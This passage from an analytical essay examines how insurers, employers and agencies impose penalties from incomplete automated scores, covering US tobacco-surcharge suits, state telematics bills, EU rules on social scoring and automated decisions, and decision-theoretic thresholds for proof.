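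Courts disagree about refunds too. Bloomberg Law's *Ascension Health Beats Tobacco Surcharge Suit as Courts Fracture* (2026) reports that in February a Missouri judge found no duty to refund, two weeks after a Texas judge found the opposite in a case against Whole Foods. Employers have also had setbacks since July. Another Missouri court let a case proceed shortly after the three rulings, and in October an Ohio judge refused to reconsider Goodyear's attempt to end a suit over its nicotine fee (Law360, *Goodyear Can't Get Redo On Toss Bid In Nicotine Fee Suit*).

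Surviving a motion to dismiss only lets a case continue, but that can be enough to make an employer settle. The hospital group Advocate Aurora Health has agreed to pay $8.95 million, according to *Advocate Aurora Health $8.95M Tobacco Surcharge Settlement* (Gendron, 2026). People who paid its surcharge may receive money without showing that they tried the alternative.

On 26 August 2026 the three departments said that, until they issue further guidance or regulations, they won't enforce the refund requirement against a plan that removes the surcharge only from the date an employee satisfies the alternative. They conceded that the text of the 2013 rules doesn't clearly require refunds. Plans must still give people enough time to complete the alternative and receive a reward, and must not use a programme as a pretext for charging sick people more.

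The guidance governs only what the departments will enforce. It doesn't bind courts or prevent employees from suing, as HR Law Watch's *Federal agencies weigh in on tobacco surcharge enforcement* (2026) points out. Appeals are pending in the federal First, Second, Sixth and Seventh Circuits, and Groom Law Group expects decisions in 2027.

### Maryland makes insurers explain

American states regulate car insurance, and Maryland has unusually detailed rules on explaining a driving score. Under the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Bulletin 24-26* (2024), an insurer must give written notice at least 45 days before a score raises a premium, and losing a discount counts as an increase. The notice must list every driving behaviour the insurer measured and used, and state what percentage of the increase comes from the monitoring programme. Insurers may not use vague wording like "based on factors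 such as". If the price rose because the customer recorded too little driving or left the programme, the notice must give that as the reason.

The insurer also has to justify the increase if the customer complains, and must produce all the relevant data it measured, even if another company collected them. The burden of proof is therefore on the insurer, whereas Robodebt put it on welfare recipients. But the notice can be brief. It might list hard braking and phone use without specifying how much each one added to the premium or which trips were involved, so a customer who was often a passenger would have to work out for herself that those trips were the problem.

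The Maryland General Assembly considered going further with *Senate Bill 351* (2026), which would require insurers to set up a process for customers to correct or appeal data they believe to be wrong. As introduced, the bill would also have stopped insurers from cancelling or refusing a policy because of driving data. A version from the previous year would have banned insurers from using driving data to set premiums at all, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2025).

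The regulator, the Maryland Insurance Administration (2026), supported the appeals process in its testimony. It mentioned numerous complaints from customers who didn't understand or agree with the reasons for a price change, and cited its survey finding that few customers could count on a lower premium. It took no position on the ban on cancellations, but thought the ban might leave Marylanders with fewer products to choose from. Some small insurers in the state sell only monitored policies.

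Insurers opposed the bill. *Testimony of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association* (2026) argued that customers can already complain to the regulator, and that most apps let drivers mark trips they took as passengers. The trade association asked whether that feature would count as an appeal. It also feared that a large number of challenges would be costly, and objected that riskier drivers would face no consequences under the cancellation ban. That last objection is overstated, since insurers could still have charged those drivers more.

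The Senate passed an amended bill 30 to 13 in March. LegiScan's *MD SB351* (2026) lists a House hearing on 31 March, and the bill then stalled in the House Judiciary Committee.

Even if the bill had passed, it would have left a gap because it covered only erroneous data, such as a trip recorded under the wrong driver. Unless the regulator read "erroneous" broadly, an insurer could have rejected a complaint that a driver braked hard to avoid a child, or that low mileage offset the hard braking, because neither shows an error in the braking data.

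### Discounts only in New York

New York has several competing proposals. The one closest to a discount-only rule would bar insurers from raising rates because of GPS data on how a vehicle is used, with some exceptions, but would allow discounts for vehicles fitted with GPS. The proposal was in committee as of January 2026, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2025).

A rule like this is meant to reduce the cost of mistakes, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. A driver with a misleading record loses a discount instead of paying a surcharge. As with insurers' own promises not to raise premiums, this protects the driver only if the insurer doesn't first raise the standard price for everyone.

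A rival bill published by the New York State Senate would allow premium increases based on driving data, with notices that follow the federal credit-reporting law. That law is a promising model because, where it applies, it lets people dispute a file as incomplete as well as inaccurate. A third bill, introduced in March 2026, focuses on what insurers must disclose.

### California's argument over AB 311

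California is the only state that doesn't let car insurers use driving data to judge how safely a person drives. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, insurers must rely on the official record of traffic convictions and crashes for which the driver was mainly at fault. AB 311 would have let customers choose monitoring instead. A committee blocked the bill on 13 August 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 311*, 2026).

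The bill contained some of the best ideas in these proposals for dealing with missing context. If a customer asked to correct a trip recorded by phone, the insurer would have had to accept the correction. It could have returned the customer to ordinary pricing only if an investigation found that they had repeatedly made fraudulent requests. Customers could also have appealed against incorrect data or how the insurer applied them.

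The July version added a review before the score could affect the price. After at least 30 days of recording, the insurer would have had to show the customer the data and offer three choices: accept a price based on it, delete it and record for at least another 30 days, or leave the programme. A driver who had spent the first month taking a relative to hospital at rush hour could have started again. A second month would not have helped a commuter who crosses a dangerous merge every day, because her new data would have had the same fault.

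Some of the bill's privacy rules would have made this harder. It barred insurers from collecting the time of a trip or the location of the car, which are needed to show that a driver braked hard because of the road. It allowed them to check whether drivers stop completely at stop signs, which could have caught those who roll through to protect a braking score. But it's hard to see how an insurer could check this without knowing where the car is, unless the car itself can recognise the signs. The bill also required insurers to delete the data once they had assigned a rating, so a customer who appealed later might have had no data to cite unless she had already asked for a copy.

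Supporters emphasised choice. Summers (2026), in *A California car insurance reform that actually makes sense*, argued that drivers should be free to trade some privacy for a lower price, as they can in other states, and that feedback may improve driving. He acknowledged that some of the evidence comes from the industry. He also worried that companies could re-identify anonymised driving data, and that insurers would escape liability for a contractor's abuses unless they knew of them. (The July text extended this to abuses that they should have known about.)

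The bill itself contains a stronger argument, that the official driving record is also partial. It cites a 2022 study of traffic stops in several American cities, which found more speeding stops in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents, even after adjusting for how much people there sped. A ticket therefore depends partly on where the police are. A driver who speeds on unpatrolled roads looks safe on the official record, but a phone would detect the speeding, even if it missed other things.

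The main objection to AB 311 is that insurers would have replaced a flawed public record with a secret one. Consumer Federation of America's *Oppose AB 311* (2026) argues that insurers could have filed their scoring models confidentially and wouldn't have had to test whether their programmes disadvantaged racial groups. Californians with a clean record are now guaranteed a 20% discount. Under the bill, a monitored driver who had never caused a crash or received a ticket could have lost that discount after the first policy term because of a score.

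This last objection is persuasive. Years without a crash are evidence about a driver, and an insurer that lets a few weeks of braking data override them ignores evidence it already has. But the state could have allowed monitoring and still protected the discount, so the objection is more a reason to change the bill than to keep driving data out of California altogether.

### Europe's ban on some social scores

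The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring, in force since February 2025, can apply to many kinds of score. It covers AI systems that evaluate people over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to either bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one where the data came from, or bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

The first condition deals with missing evidence by keeping the judgement narrow. It applies to the town that withdraws benefits over late library books, but not to an insurer that uses driving data to price car insurance. The second condition is vaguer, but it could apply when an insurer heavily penalises a trivial fault.

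The ban on social scoring doesn't require the operator of a lawful score to look for further evidence. Other parts of the Act set rules on matters such as data quality and human oversight for high-risk systems, including many that evaluate workers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, but the proposal did not remove the ban.

### Solely automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

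Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Dismissal would qualify, and losing an insurance policy probably would too, but a small change in a premium might not.

Companies can still automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. If they rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The right to give a point of view is the most useful for someone with an unseen offset, because it isn't limited to errors in the data. But the article doesn't specify how thoroughly the company must investigate what the person tells it.

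Companies used to be able to avoid these requirements easily by having one company produce the score and another make the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. When a woman who had been refused a loan asked how it had worked out hers, the agency told her only in broad terms. It argued that it merely supplied a number and the lender made the decision. If that were right, she would have had little recourse, because the only company that had made a decision couldn't explain the score.

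In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could cover a company that calculates driving scores for insurers, if the score largely determines whether a customer keeps a policy. It is less likely to apply where the score is one of many factors.

The court added to this in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had turned down after an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system used their data, and that handing over a complicated formula isn't enough. One way to comply is to explain how different data would have changed the result. A driver might learn, for example, that 20 wrongly attributed passenger trips had put them in a higher price band, and so have a reason to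 get the trips corrected.

Article 16 of the GDPR gets less attention but fits the problem better. It gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement of their own. Whether data are incomplete depends on what the company uses them for. A log of hard stops might be complete for studying a road but incomplete for judging a driver. The right could help the driver who braked for a child, though it covers what goes in the file and doesn't guarantee that the score will change.

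In November 2025 the Commission also proposed amending Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it instead. People would keep the right to human intervention afterwards, but more of them would have to rely on it.

### Platform workers

The Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, including the self-employed. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Workers' practical rights depend on those national laws, so workers in a country that misses the deadline have to rely largely on the GDPR until it passes its law.

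The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. This goes further than Article 22, which allows exceptions. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and provide a contact person with the competence and authority to discuss it. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a precise and substantiated reply. It must correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights, or pay compensation if it can't.

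These are good protections against the sort of review that the Amsterdam court found little more than symbolic. But the directive doesn't expressly require the platform to hear from the worker before it suspends the account. The person who suspends a courier because his selfie failed to match might have seen only the mismatch. The courier would get reasons on the day he lost his income and could wait two weeks for a reply.

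The directive also wouldn't help an employee whose ordinary employer cuts a bonus because of what a camera in the van recorded. That employee would have to rely on the GDPR, national employment law or a union agreement.

### Better evidence, or only a second look

Most of these laws improve people's ability to contest a score, but fewer improve the evidence before the penalty. Maryland requires insurers to justify an increase, but they can do so with the data they already have. The wellness rule best protects someone with an unseen offset, by making the offset unnecessary.

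A human reviewer can catch an absurd result, such as a car recorded at 125 miles per hour in a traffic jam, but can't learn from the trip log alone that a child ran into the road. Somebody has to ask the driver, and only AB 311 would have made insurers show customers their data before setting the price.

Few figures show how often people appeal. Maryland's regulator mentions "numerous complaints" without giving a number, and the insurers' warning about many challenges is a prediction. The best figures come from other systems, such as Michigan's, where about 7% of fraud findings went to appeal, and trucking, where the smallest carriers disputed hardly any of their crashes.

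If an insurer wrongly raises the premiums of 1,000 drivers and 7% of them appeal, 930 still pay the higher premium even if every appeal succeeds. Drivers might appeal less often than this, since the people in Michigan were accused of fraud and faced penalties of thousands of dollars, while a driver who has lost a $100 discount may decide that an appeal isn't worth an afternoon on the phone.

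## When missing evidence should bar a penalty

If hardly anyone contests a score, the operator has to decide for itself whether an incomplete record justifies a penalty. Missing facts matter only if they could change that decision. So the operator must first decide whether good conduct elsewhere should count at all, and then how much evidence it needs.

### Should good conduct elsewhere count?

A simple deontological view holds that anyone who breaks a rule should be penalised, whatever else they do. A driver who does 60 miles per hour past a school owes the fine, however careful she is for the rest of the year. A simple utilitarian view considers the net effect of a person's behaviour, so someone who does as much good as harm should not be penalised.

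The philosopher Amanda Askell explores the second view in *Can we offset immorality?* She treats offsetting as making up for a harm with an act of equal or greater moral value that the person wouldn't otherwise have done. In one of her examples, someone thinks eating steak is wrong because buying it leads farmers to breed more cows that will have bad lives. If a steak causes 10 units of expected harm and a $50 gift to an animal charity does 50 units of good, then eating the steak and giving the money leaves the world better off than doing neither.

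This reasoning has no obvious limit. If only the total counts, the money could go to a charity for people instead of animals, and a high enough payment could seem to excuse theft or torture. Askell replies that a serious wrong is rarely part of the best option, that a society where people could buy their way out of wrongdoing would be terrible to live in, and that someone who gets used to offsetting will probably do more harm. She concludes that people may offset at most trivial wrongs. But she admits that these replies depend on how the world happens to be, which she thinks should trouble anyone who judges acts by harm alone.

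Her definition excludes some of the offsets that matter most to insurers. Driver A covers only 3,000 miles a year, probably because she lives near her work, so her low mileage doesn't make up for anything in the moral sense. The insurer should still count her mileage, because it expects fewer claims from her. The insurer might object that A could also brake gently, but driver B could also drive less, and the insurer doesn't hold that against him.

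Johnson and Ahn's *Principles of moral accounting* reports nine studies of how people weigh good acts against bad ones. Participants recruited online read short stories about someone who did harm and sometimes also did good. In the first study, 82 people rated ten such characters from −5 (very much blamed) to 5 (very much praised). A character who dropped two pounds of litter and later picked up two pounds was still blamed, but much less than one who only littered. The difference was about 1.07 standard deviations. Picking up twice as much litter improved the ratings by only another 0.25 standard deviations.

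Blame also depended on the order of the acts and how similar they were. People judged a character more harshly when the good act came before the harm, as if the character were using up credit earned by the good act. They blamed a litterer less for cleaning up the same neighbourhood than for cleaning up a different city. Mowing a neighbour's lawn seemed to reduce blame slightly less than cleaning up a different city, but that difference was not significant.

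Johnson and Ahn think people use the acts mainly as evidence of character. When the stories said that the person felt guilt or shame, people blamed them less, although the harm and the repair were the same. Net harm also influenced blame, while the sense that an act broke a moral rule had less effect. That comparison is less convincing than the others because it relied partly on a statistical model with three explanations for only ten stories. Some of the harms were also minor, such as using plastic bags or taking a flight, so people might not forgive benefit fraud on the same terms. A survey can also show what people find fair without showing that they are right.

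The net-effect view suits pricing, where only the forecast matters, and the other view suits deciding whether someone broke a rule. Even when deciding that, the studies suggest many people would want good conduct elsewhere to reduce the punishment. Rating a whole person's trustworthiness is hardest, because people judge character partly by motive and remorse, which sensors don't record.

### How sure the operator should be

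Some facts may still be missing after the operator has decided which ones count. In 1968 the legal scholar John Kaplan proposed a way to decide how probable guilt must be before a court convicts. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* sets out his method. The same reasoning works for any penalty.

Let p be the probability that the person is at fault, F the cost of a false penalty and M the cost of missing a real fault. Penalising has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the person may be blameless. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. The operator should penalise when doing nothing costs more:

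p × M > (1 − p) × F

Adding p × F to both sides and dividing by F + M gives the threshold:

p > F/(F + M)

If a false penalty is nine times as bad as a missed fault, F is 9, M is 1 and the threshold is 0.9. At a 0.8 probability of fault, the expected loss is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 from penalising and 0.8 from not penalising. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, roughly the standard in ordinary civil cases.

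Critics objected that Kaplan's formula ignores the value of getting a case right. If a correct penalty also does 2 units of good by deterring others, missing a fault loses that benefit too, so M rises from 1 to 3 and the threshold falls to 9/12, or 0.75. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, defends the simpler formula for criminal courts because he considers a correct conviction and a correct acquittal equally just. He deliberately leaves out deterrence. That makes sense for a judge who cares only about giving defendants what they deserve, but less sense for an insurer or a tax office.

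Günther also argues that a harsher punishment should require stronger proof, because it does more harm to an innocent person. In his example, every three years in prison count as one unit of severity. The required probability of guilt is then about 0.91 for murder, which carries up to 30 years under Dutch law, and about 0.57 for theft, which carries up to four years and a fine. The threshold for theft seems too low to me for a prison sentence, since up to 43% of the people convicted at that threshold could be innocent. Günther leaves the right scale for later research. Still, requiring stronger proof for harsher punishments is plausible. Michigan's agency needed better evidence to charge someone a fraud penalty of four times an overpayment than to ask for the overpayment back. American courts often require "clear and convincing" evidence of fraud, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's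 *Legal Probabilism* puts at a probability of roughly 0.75 to 0.8.

Whether missing evidence should bar a penalty depends heavily on whose costs the operator counts. Suppose a mistaken debt notice costs an agency $50 in staff time and costs the recipient $4,000, while a missed debt costs the agency $500. An agency that counts only its own costs would send the notice once the probability that the debt is real exceeds 50/550, or about 9%. Counting the recipient's loss as well raises that threshold to 4,050/4,550, or about 89%.

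A threshold of 0.9 is also hard to reach. Suppose one worker in ten is breaking a rule, and a detector flags 90% of those workers and 5% of the others. Among 1,000 workers, it flags 90 rule-breakers and 45 innocent people, so a flagged worker has about a 67% chance of being at fault. To reach 90%, the detector would have to flag rule-breakers at 81 times the rate of other workers, but its actual rate is 18 times theirs.

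Pricing doesn't need a threshold of this kind. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, a criminal court can decline to punish anyone, but once an accident has happened somebody has to bear the cost. An insurer that undercharges a risky driver leaves other customers to pay. An insurer can also charge in proportion to the probability, whereas an employer can't partly dismiss a worker.

### When a high probability is not enough

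Many people think that even a very high probability can be the wrong kind of evidence. The best-known examples come from trials:

- A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, and only 499 paid. There were no paper tickets, and no witness can identify who paid. The organiser sues one spectator, who is 50.1% likely to have sneaked in.
- A bus runs down a colour-blind woman in a town where one company owns 80% of the buses. She sues that company with no other evidence.
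- In a yard of 100 prisoners, 99 join in killing a guard. The prosecutor charges one of the 100, picked at random.

In each case the probability is above the usual threshold, but many people feel that the court shouldn't find against the defendant. The philosopher L. J. Cohen devised the rodeo case in 1977.

Some scholars think the feeling is mistaken, because eyewitnesses are often wrong and relying on good statistics could make trials more accurate overall. They also argue that all evidence involves some comparison with a group. A court that believes a confident witness relies on how often such witnesses are right. American appeal courts have accepted a DNA match from a database search as enough to convict without other evidence, and the strength of such a match is largely statistical.

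One proposed explanation for why the feeling is right is that a person belongs to many groups, and the choice of group can change the answer. After police caught Charles Shonubi smuggling heroin through JFK Airport, an expert used records of 117 other smugglers to estimate how much he had carried on earlier trips. Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and the records of other toll collectors would have suggested a very different amount. Similarly, a driver who brakes hard may also be a low-mileage driver, or a commuter who crosses a dangerous merge. A group defined only by what the app records is convenient, but not necessarily the right one.

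Another explanation, which I find the most useful for automated penalties, concerns incentives. If the rodeo can win against any spectator by citing the attendance figures, buying a ticket gives no legal protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes an argument of this kind to the Swedish legal scholar Christian Dahlman. Robodebt's averaging had the same fault, since honest reporting did not protect people from a debt notice. A driving score does better, because a driver can usually improve it by driving differently. But a surcharge for living in a particular area gives its residents no reason to drive well.

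In *Trial by Mathematics*, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe concluded that courts should not generally use mathematical methods of proof, even if they made verdicts more accurate, because they would conflict too badly with other values. He worried that jurors would come to see their task as mechanical. That worry applies less to software, which already works mechanically. Publishing the software's threshold would at least let people argue about it.

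### How much of the evidence is in

Evidence can all point one way and still be incomplete. The economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of evidence behind it. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but Keynes thought it always adds weight, because the conclusion then rests on more evidence. *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* reports an objection by Jochen Runde, who argues that new evidence can reveal that we know less than we thought. For example, an insurer that learns that three people share a car has gained a relevant fact, but is now less sure whose braking it has been scoring.

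Cohen also pointed out that if the evidence gives a claim a probability of only 10%, the rules of probability give its opposite 90%, even if the evidence barely bears on either. An agency with no evidence that a claimant made an honest mistake may conclude that fraud is very likely, when it should conclude that it hasn't looked. The usual reply is to compare how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. If the two probabilities are about equal, the evidence supports neither side.

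The legal scholar Dale Nance has built a theory of legal proof around the distinction between how strongly the evidence favours one side and how much evidence the court has considered, which he sets out in *The Burdens of Proof*. His earlier *Evidential Completeness and the Burden of Proof* (1998) deals with evidence that the parties should have presented but didn't. In his view, a court shouldn't find against a defendant if it lacks evidence that a conscientious investigation would have produced.

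This explains the bus case better than the rodeo case. The woman's lawyers could perhaps have checked timetables or looked for damage on the buses, but at the rodeo there is nothing more to find. Automated penalties usually resemble the bus case because somebody often has the missing evidence. Many of Robodebt's victims, or their employers, had the payslips.

Reaching the threshold for a penalty doesn't settle whether to penalise now, because a further check may be worth making first. Suppose a system has flagged 100 people, of whom 92 are at fault, and a false penalty does nine times as much harm as a missed fault. The probability of fault is 0.92, above the threshold of 0.9, so penalising everyone does less harm than penalising no one (8 × 9 = 72 units, against 92). But if a simple check would clear six of the eight innocent people, the harm from false penalties would fall to 18. The check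 is worth making if its burden is less than 0.54 units per person, or about half the harm of a missed fault. A class exercise in Linköping University's *Meeting 13* raises the same issue with a court that has already passed a threshold of 0.98 but thinks that more evidence could change its decision.

### Working with a range

Operators often don't know how likely a missing fact is to excuse someone, but they may know how much difference the missing facts could make. The economist Charles Manski is known for urging researchers to report the full range of answers their data allow before adding assumptions to narrow it.

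Suppose a driver's recorded braking implies 1.2 times the average risk of a crash over the year. The app doesn't record mileage, night driving or attention, and together these could multiply the risk by anything from 0.7 to 1.1. The driver's true risk is then somewhere between these figures:

- Lowest: 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 times the average
- Highest: 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32 times the average

The range includes 1, so the record doesn't show that this driver is riskier than average. Her braking figure would have to exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43, for the whole range to be above 1. More braking data wouldn't help, because it would make the 1.2 more precise but leave the other factors just as uncertain.

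An odometer reading might help a lot. If it showed ordinary mileage, narrowing the unseen factors to between 0.9 and 1.1, her risk would be between 1.08 and 1.32 times the average, and the insurer could say she was riskier than average. If it showed very low mileage, narrowing them to between 0.7 and 0.8, her risk would be between 0.84 and 0.96 times the average, and she would deserve a discount.

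This method is weak because whoever sets the limits largely decides the result. An insurer that assumed the unseen factors ran only from 0.95 to 1.05 would get a range of 1.14 to 1.26 and could justify the surcharge. A critic who allowed them to go as low as 0.1 could block almost any surcharge. The limits should therefore come from data, such as the mileage and claims of a sample of customers the insurer has studied more closely.

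### Gather more, abstain or ask

When the record can't settle the matter, the operator can investigate, hold back, or invite the person to supply what is missing. Suppose a delivery platform's software flags 100 couriers for fraud, of whom 70 are guilty and 30 aren't. A false penalty again costs 9 and a missed fault 1:

| Response | False penalties | Missed faults | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
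| Penalise all 100 | 30 | 0 | 270 |
| Abstain | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Ask the couriers, and half of the innocent ones clear themselves | 15 | 0 | 135 |
| Investigate, and clear 27 of the 30 innocent couriers | 3 | 0 | 27, plus the cost of 100 investigations |

Asking couriers before penalising them is much better than penalising everyone, but worse than doing nothing, because too many innocent couriers still lose their accounts. For asking to be better than doing nothing, at least 23 of the 30 would have to clear themselves. That seems ambitious, given that only about 7% of Michigan's fraud findings were appealed, although answering a question before a penalty is easier than appealing afterwards.

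Asking the courier has advantages, though. The courier often already knows the missing fact, and couriers who aren't flagged don't have to disclose anything. But the operator may treat a failure to reply as an admission, as happened in Robodebt. If a courier doesn't reply, the platform should investigate or withhold the penalty. American wellness rules avoid this problem by giving people another way to earn the reward, so nobody has to prove an offset.

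Investigating is the best option here if each investigation costs less than 0.43 times as much as a missed fault. Operators who must pay for investigations also have a reason to flag fewer innocent people. But when the penalty is a lost $100 discount, a proper investigation will often cost more than the mistake it would prevent.

In that case the operator can abstain, or reduce the penalty until the evidence is good enough for it. At a probability of 0.7, a penalty is worth imposing only if a false one costs less than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 times as much as a missed fault. Suspending an account would fail that test in this example, but a warning might pass it. (If a warning also does less to stop fraud, M is lower too, so the case for it isn't quite as strong as this suggests.)

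Withholding penalties when evidence is missing can also encourage people to hide their behaviour. If drivers learn that an insurer never raises prices when it has little data, some will leave their phones at home. The insurer can respond by returning those drivers to the ordinary price, which removes the reward for hiding without accusing anyone.

### The objection that insurers price on averages

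Insurers charge young drivers more because young drivers as a group have more crashes. They have never had to prove that a particular customer will crash, and a rule requiring such proof would end most insurance.

This is a good objection to applying a penalty threshold to ordinary prices. In the example above, suppose the unseen factors average 0.9 among all drivers with the same braking record. Their average risk is then 1.2 × 0.9, or 1.08, so the insurer needs to charge them about 8% more than average to cover their claims, and it can do this without knowing which of them are safer than they look. Courts have sometimes divided costs in a similar way. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), nobody could tell which company had made the drug that harmed the plaintiff, so California's Supreme Court assigned liability by market share.

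However, courts don't always accept charges based on accurate averages. In *Exploring the Resistance to Data Technology*, a draft article defending driver monitoring, the law professor Ben-Shahar describes a 1978 case in which a Los Angeles employer had required women to pay more into their pensions because women live longer on average. The US Supreme Court ruled against the employer because any particular woman might not live longer. The EU's Court of Justice has also rejected sex-based insurance prices, but many American states allow them if the statistics are sound.

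The argument from averages also justifies only setting a price. Cancelling the policy or telling the next insurer that the customer is dangerous relies on a judgement about that particular driver, and even among the worst-scoring drivers in Jin and Vasserman's data, most had no claim in the next six months.

### The privacy cost of seeing more

To find every offset, an insurer might have to record where customers go, who travels with them and how well they sleep. At some point it would be better to tolerate a few more mistakes than to collect more data.

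Ben-Shahar thinks critics exaggerate the privacy cost of monitoring. Drivers have to opt in, which he considers unusually good evidence of consent. He notes that the Consumer Federation of America blamed slow adoption on privacy worries, and that its evidence was an online article quoting one driver in San Diego. He weighs these concerns against a roughly 30% reduction in fatal accidents.

That last figure needs caution. Jin and Vasserman's 30% refers to claims among volunteers, not deaths. Another study Ben-Shahar cites, by Reimers and Shiller, found that fatal accidents fell by 4.61% after about 9% of drivers enrolled. From this, he calculates that enrolled drivers' fatal accidents must have fallen by 51%, which he says seems almost too good to be true. Even if monitoring saves many lives, the studies don't show that recording more would make penalties fairer. Their drivers improved while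 insurers recorded fairly basic things such as braking, speed and mileage.

Operators can often reduce false penalties without recording much more. An odometer reading reveals almost nothing about someone's private life and may answer the most important question about a low-mileage driver. A camera pointed at the driver's face reveals far more and may help only in the fewer cases that depend on attention. It makes sense to collect the least intrusive useful fact first and stop when the remaining facts couldn't change the decision.

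Another possibility is to keep detailed records on the driver's own phone, so that the insurer sees a trip only if the driver wants to contest it. This is probably the best compromise, but a driver with a good excuse may not want to reveal a visit to a clinic or a lawyer, and if most people open their records, refusing will look like guilt. The records can also end up in court. Ben-Shahar doubts that this is a serious worry when the data have helped to convict murderers and hit-and-run drivers, but he also cites a report that lawyers can subpoena them in divorce cases.

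### The older measures may be worse

If regulators demand too much of driving data, insurers will keep using marital status, credit scores and home addresses, which are even weaker evidence of how someone drives. According to Ben-Shahar, people with poor credit pay 122% more for car insurance than people with the best credit, or about $1,566 a year. Married drivers pay about 6.5% less than single ones, though he points out that getting married doesn't make a 28-year-old man a better driver overnight.

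An imperfect driving score that a driver can improve is fairer than a credit score that she can't change by driving well. This is a strong argument against banning insurers from using driving data to set prices. But it holds only if the driving score replaces the credit score, and in the Canadian insurer's real records, credit scores kept much of their predictive value even after the researchers added driving data.

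Ben-Shahar also criticises rules that let insurers use driving data for discounts but not for surcharges, such as the guidelines from New York's insurance regulator. If an insurer can't charge dangerous drivers more, its other customers have to cover their claims. A regulator could respond by allowing modest surcharges that match average claims, while requiring much better evidence before an insurer cancels a policy.
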